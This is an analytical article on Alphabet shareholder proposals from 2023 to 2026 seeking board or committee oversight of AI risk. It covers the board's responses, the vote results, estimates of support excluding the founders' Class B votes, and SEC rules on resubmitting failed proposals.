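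## What shareholders asked for and how they voted

Some of Alphabet's shareholders put forward proposals on how the board oversees risk or AI at the annual meetings in 2023, 2024 and 2026. All three failed, with less support each time. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have enough votes to defeat any proposal, but most of the other votes also went against these three proposals.

The filers worded all three proposals as requests, so the board could have declined them even after a majority vote. Harrington Investments (2023), which led the first, conceded that the share structure made a majority impossible for any proposal the company opposed. It hoped that strong support from large institutional investors could still "push the company to act".

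### Three requests in four years

Harrington, a Californian investment firm, filed its proposal jointly with the asset managers Aviva Investors and Nordea and an individual shareholder. They asked the board to commission an independent assessment of the Audit and Compliance Committee. According to Alphabet's *2023 Proxy Statement* (2023), the reviewers would have examined how the committee oversees material risks to "public well-being", beyond what the law requires, and published a report by September 2024. AI was one concern, alongside privacy, competition and harmful content on YouTube.

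The Investor Alliance for Human Rights published this proposal under the misleading title "Establish a Risk Oversight Committee". The filers asked only for a review. They mentioned a separate committee in their supporting statement as one measure the reviewers might recommend, along with training for directors and an anonymous way for employees to report problems to the board.

The 2024 proposal was the first of the three to focus on AI. Trillium ESG Global Equity Fund led it, and two communities of Benedictine sisters were among the co-filers. According to Alphabet's *2024 Proxy Statement* (2024), the shareholders asked the board to amend the "purpose" section of the same committee's charter to make it responsible for overseeing Alphabet's "artificial intelligence activities". The committee would also have had to ensure management's "comprehensive and complete implementation" of Google's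 AI Principles.

The proposal asked a lot of part-time directors, who can check whether managers are following a policy but can hardly ensure that thousands of engineers follow it completely. It would also have tied the charter to a document that the company could rewrite, as Google did eight months after the vote, when it dropped its pledges on weapons and surveillance. Still, a committee with this duty would have had a clear reason to question the change.

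In 2025 shareholders voted on requests for reports. Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Rejects Studying AI Risk on Human Rights, Free Speech* (2025) describes three AI proposals, all of which shareholders voted down. One came from SHARE, the Canadian shareholder group that also submitted Proposal 12 in 2026.

SHARE filed Proposal 12 on behalf of the pension plan of the United Church of Canada. The co-filers included the fund manager Parnassus Investments and the Danish pension company PFA, according to SHARE (2026). The filers asked the board to update the Audit Committee's charter to provide "formal oversight" of the responsible development and deployment of AI, and of AI risks that may affect the human rights of users and others. The committee would also have discussed with the full board whatever it considered significant about Alphabet's AI strategy, AI regulation and the company's AI policies.

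| Year | Lead filer | Request | Votes for | Votes cast | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Harrington Investments | Independent review of the Audit and Compliance Committee | 1,070 million | 12.83 billion | 8.34% |
| 2024 | Trillium ESG Global Equity Fund | Add AI and the AI Principles to that committee's charter | 935 million | 12.65 billion | 7.39% |
| 2026 | SHARE | Add responsible AI and human rights to the Audit Committee's charter | 461 million | 12.37 billion | 3.73% |

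The totals for the first two years come from Alphabet's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023) and *Form 8-K* (2024). The 2026 totals come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), a financial data provider's analysis that takes them from the company's 11 June filing. "Votes cast" here includes abstentions, which Alphabet counts when it decides whether a proposal has passed. Some investor databases exclude abstentions and so show slightly higher support. For example, PRI, an international network for responsible investment, gives 7.40% for the 2024 proposal.

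### The board's three answers

The board opposed each proposal on the ground that it already had suitable oversight in place, but it described that oversight differently each time.

In 2023 Alphabet gave the Audit and Compliance Committee "primary responsibility" for a group of risks that included AI, and the committee could pass issues up to the full board. In 2024 Alphabet said the committee and the full board both oversaw AI, and that the committee's charter didn't need to name AI because its broad risk categories already covered it. By 2026 the full board had become the main overseer, and the new Risk Committee was to help "as needed".

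Any of these arrangements could be reasonable, and the board had reorganised its committees before giving the third answer. But a shareholder might have voted against the 2024 proposal because the charter already covered AI. That charter mentioned privacy and civil and human rights, which the board's reply that year had listed among the areas AI might affect. Eighteen months later, the board adopted two new charters that omitted them.

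This history supports one of SHARE's main arguments in 2026. SHARE welcomed the board's explanation of who oversees AI, but objected that "comments prompted by a shareholder proposal" are no substitute for a duty written into a charter. A board can change a charter too, but it then has a new version to publish, which outsiders can compare with the old one.

Harrington had asked about an anonymous channel to the board, and Alphabet replied in 2023 that employees could already use one for accounting matters "or other relevant risks". A channel that covers those other risks may still exist, but neither current charter guarantees it.

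Harrington Investments and the board disagreed that year mostly about whether a review was worth the trouble. The board argued that outsiders unfamiliar with the company might distract directors from their work, and that past evaluations had found no significant problem with the scope of the committee's responsibilities. Harrington replied that reviewers would mostly read papers the committee already had, and would need only a few hours of its members' time. Harrington was more convincing about how much of a burden a review would be. A review might also have tested the board's confidence in the committee's scope, which the board narrowed two years later to settle a lawsuit.

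### The 2026 arguments

The board's central claim in 2026 was that regular discussions among all ten directors ensure "clear accountability" for AI. SHARE thought this left accountability unclear, because no committee was assigned AI oversight in writing. SHARE had the better argument on the safety of frontier models, which one committee could sensibly oversee.

Proposal 12 would have only partly achieved SHARE's aims. SHARE wanted shareholders to be assured that the board systematically monitors critical AI risks and that a defined route exists for bringing AI problems to the board's attention. The requested charter wording would have specified what the Audit Committee should monitor, but it set no timetable and didn't require managers to report anything, not even a dangerous test result.

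The board argued that broad categories let its committees respond as risks change. SHARE answered that naming AI would not stop them from doing so. That is surely right, because the Audit Committee's charter already names reliability, business continuity and capacity, and the committee can still look at other operational risks.

In its 2024 reply, the board made the better argument that including or omitting an issue in a charter doesn't show how much time a committee spends on it. That is true, but if the wording makes so little difference to the committee's work, adding AI to the charter would do little harm. A board might have a legal reason to resist, because shareholders who sue after an accident could point to a named duty that directors had neglected, but Alphabet's board didn't give that reason in its replies.

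Both sides overstated the importance of expertise. The board treated its directors' experience as a reason not to change the charter, but a board can have both expert directors and a clear division of work. Harrington had made a similar point in 2023, when it complained that the board was defending skills nobody had questioned. SHARE claimed that giving the Audit Committee oversight of AI would ensure "specialized expertise", but Martin Chávez would still have been the committee's only member with training in AI.

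The board also pointed to Google's yearly progress reports on responsible AI and to the model cards it publishes with its models. SHARE replied, and was largely correct, that these documents cover operations rather than the board's oversight. A model card can show how Gemini performed on a cybersecurity test without showing whether any director saw the result. The progress report does mention a council that includes directors, but that council only advises.

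Some of SHARE's evidence was weak. In the supporting statement, it used the shareholder lawsuit that Alphabet settled in 2025 to illustrate the cost of "unaddressed vulnerabilities in AI governance systems", but that case was about competition law. SHARE also cited Google's $68 million settlement over claims that Google Assistant had recorded private conversations, which is little evidence of how directors oversee frontier models. A better example was the settlement that Google and the start-up Character.AI reached in lawsuits alleging that chatbots had harmed minors, although a settlement doesn't establish what Alphabet's board knew.

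SHARE named six companies whose boards had assigned oversight of AI to a committee: Microsoft, Meta, Accenture, eBay, Cisco and Comcast. Alphabet's board did not address the comparison in its reply. Only Microsoft and Meta build large general-purpose models of their own, but the list shows that a committee can still function when its charter mentions AI.

### Why the Audit Committee was a poor choice

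Alphabet's Risk Committee already existed when SHARE wrote Proposal 12. The subjects it oversees are much closer to SHARE's concerns than the Audit Committee's work on accounts and infrastructure. SHARE probably chose the Audit Committee because the charter of that committee's predecessor had included civil and human rights.

The Risk Committee's charter exempts it from any risk that another committee oversees directly, so it could have stopped overseeing the human rights risks of AI if the board had given them to the Audit Committee. The settlement that created the Risk Committee also required the board to move certain regulatory matters out of the Audit Committee's charter. Proposal 12 would have added the regulatory risks of AI to that charter, so the board might have had to use the settlement's amendment procedure.

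In practice the same three directors sit on both committees, so they would have handled the subject either way. SHARE's letter to investors was also more flexible than its proposal, and referred to adding AI to "relevant committee charters". But shareholders could vote only on the proposal, and an investor who wanted AI in a charter could reasonably have voted no because they thought it was the wrong charter.

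The emphasis on human rights may have caused another difficulty. A face-recognition product that misidentifies Black people clearly raises a human rights issue, but a model that helps criminals attack hospitals fits better under "responsible development", a phrase SHARE didn't define.

### Removing the founders' votes

Page and Brin hold most of Alphabet's Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Alphabet doesn't publish results by class of share, but it is possible to estimate how everyone else voted on Proposal 12:

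1. Shareholders cast 12.37 billion votes, including abstentions, and about 461 million of them were in favour. That is 3.73%.
2. The 835.8 million Class B shares carried 8.36 billion votes. Assume that their holders used all of them and voted against.
3. Without those votes, 4.01 billion remain.
4. The 461 million votes in favour are about 11.5% of that remainder.

*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* arrives at the same figure and calls the method conservative. For a shareholder proposal, however, 11.5% is an upper limit on support among Class A votes. Support would be lower if some Class B holders voted in favour, because fewer of the 461 million votes for the proposal would have come from Class A. It would also be lower if some Class B holders didn't vote, because more of the total votes cast would have come from Class A.

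About 3.5 billion Class A votes went against Proposal 12, more than seven for every one in favour. The founders' control made the defeat certain, but the proposal would have lost heavily even without their votes. Their control does explain the defeat of a proposal to give every share an equal vote, which won 31.10% overall but an estimated 95.9% when Class B votes are excluded.

Support among other shareholders has also fallen. For the earlier years, the votes against equal voting rights give a rough estimate of the Class B total, because the founders had strong reason to oppose that proposal and hardly anyone else did. On this basis, support excluding Class B votes was about 27% for Harrington's proposal in 2023 and 24% for Trillium's in 2024, both more than double SHARE's 11.5%.

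### What investors' reasons are known

There is no known public record of what ISS or Glass Lewis, the two main firms that advise investors on voting, recommended on Proposal 12, or of how any large investor voted on it. The reasons for its defeat are therefore partly guesswork. However, US mutual funds must report their votes to the SEC each year, so a reader can look up how a particular fund voted.

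Glass Lewis's general policy accepts oversight by a full board if it is clearly disclosed, and an investor who followed that policy could have decided that the board's reply was clear enough. This would help explain why Proposal 12 got so few votes when about half of the US investors in Glass Lewis's survey wanted AI oversight put in writing. The survey also counted investors rather than shares, which are what count in a ballot, so a few very large fund managers could account for much of the difference.

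A few smaller investors explained their support for the earlier proposals. In PRI's *Performance Review of Audit and Compliance Committee*, the Italian fund manager Anima said the 2023 review would give shareholders more information on how the company managed its risks. EdenTree, a British fund manager, backed the 2024 proposal because it would "codify AI oversight already being performed by the audit committee", according to PRI. The board had also said that the committee was already overseeing AI, but concluded that this made a charter change unnecessary.

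Shareholders could also have protested by voting against the directors responsible for risk, but few did. Roger Ferguson, who chairs the Audit and Risk Committees, won 98.5% of the vote in 2026, and Chávez won 98.9%. Even without the Class B votes, each won an estimated 95% or more. Most outside shareholders apparently weren't unhappy enough about AI to vote against them.

### Stronger support for reports

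Other AI proposals at the same meeting received much more support than Proposal 12. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, asked for a yearly report on the risks of using outside data improperly to develop AI. Vancity Investment Management, a Canadian fund manager, asked for an outside assessment of what more Alphabet could do about false information from its AI.

| 2026 proposal | Votes for | Support | Estimate without Class B votes |
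|---|---|---|---|
| Report on AI data use | 1,511 million | 12.21% | 37.6% |
| Assessment of AI misinformation | 1,146 million | 9.26% | 28.6% |
| AI in the Audit Committee's charter (Proposal 12) | 461 million | 3.73% | 11.5% |
| Report on water use and AI development | 185 million | 1.50% | 4.6% |

More than a third of the Class A votes may therefore have gone to the data proposal, which suggests that outside shareholders had some concern about AI. They may have preferred a report because it would give them information without changing how the board works. Alphabet had also faced costly privacy and copyright cases, which made the risks of misusing data easy to understand. Asking for a report isn't enough to win support, since the water proposal asked for one too and did poorly.

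The pattern was the same in 2024, when a proposal for a report on AI misinformation won 17.6% of the vote and Trillium's charter amendment won 7.4%. A proposal for a human rights assessment of Alphabet's AI-driven advertising won 18.5%, or 2.34 billion votes.

SHARE's choice of committee may not have been the main reason for its poor result. Support for action on AI misinformation fell from 17.6% to 9.3% between 2024 and 2026, almost as steep a fall as the one from Trillium's 7.4% to SHARE's 3.7%. Some of the decline may therefore reflect weaker support for proposals on social issues in general. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) reports that shareholders filed fewer proposals on social issues in 2026, even as the number of AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta reached double digits for the first time. The comparison is rough because the two misinformation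 proposals came from different filers and made different requests.

### The Risk Committee came first

Alphabet created the Risk Committee in October 2025 as a result of the settlement of the competition lawsuit. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* suggests that Proposal 12 influenced the company before the vote, because Alphabet cited the new committee in opposing the proposal. But the proposal could not have prompted the committee's creation, because SHARE's supporting statement criticises the charter changes of that October, so SHARE wrote it afterwards.

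No evidence links Harrington's 2023 proposal to the settlement, and the pension funds had sued more than a year before shareholders voted on it. The proposal is still a slightly better candidate for having influenced the settlement, since it raised the possibility of a separate risk committee.

Proposal 12 failed, but it prompted the board to explain in its reply how it divides the oversight of AI between the full board and three committees. According to SHARE, this was the board's first such explanation since the reorganisation.

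### Whether the request can return in 2027

A shareholder who wants to repeat the request faces an SEC rule on failed proposals. Under Rule 14a-8, as amended in 2020, a company may leave out a proposal if it addresses substantially the same subject as one from the previous five calendar years. This applies only if the latest vote took place in the previous three calendar years and support was below a threshold:

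- 5% if shareholders have voted on the subject once
- 15% if they have voted on it twice
- 25% if they have voted on it three or more times

The SEC excludes abstentions for this purpose, which raises Proposal 12's support only to 3.74%, still below the lowest threshold. Trillium's 2024 proposal probably counts as an earlier vote on the same subject, which would raise the threshold to 15%, and Proposal 12 would miss that too. Unless the SEC has since changed these limits, Alphabet can keep the request off its ballot until the 2030 meeting, though it could still choose to include it.

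Replacing "Audit Committee" with "Risk Committee" would probably not avoid the rule, because the rule depends on a proposal's subject, not its exact wording. Shareholders might have a better chance with a narrower request, such as asking Alphabet to report whether the Risk Committee sees the results of dangerous-capability tests before each major Gemini release. Alphabet could still argue that this is the same subject.

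The more popular AI proposals are also at risk of being excluded from the 2027 ballot. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* concludes that the data use proposal can return that year, but it bases the thresholds on years instead of how many times shareholders have voted on a subject. Shareholders voted on data use in 2025 and 2026, so the proposal needed 15% and won about 12%. The misinformation proposal would also fall short if the 2024 version counts as the same subject under the SEC's test. The equal voting rights proposal won 31%, which clears every threshold.

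No new proposal on the board's oversight of AI had become public by early December 2026. Shareholders probably have until about 25 December to submit one, since the deadline normally falls 120 days before the anniversary of the last proxy statement. Any proposal they submit may not become public until the next proxy statement in the spring.

A shareholder can also present a proposal at the meeting without having it printed in the proxy statement, but most investors vote in advance. In 2023, one shareholder presented a proposal on executives' stock awards this way, and Alphabet counted 8,959 votes in favour out of 12.8 billion.
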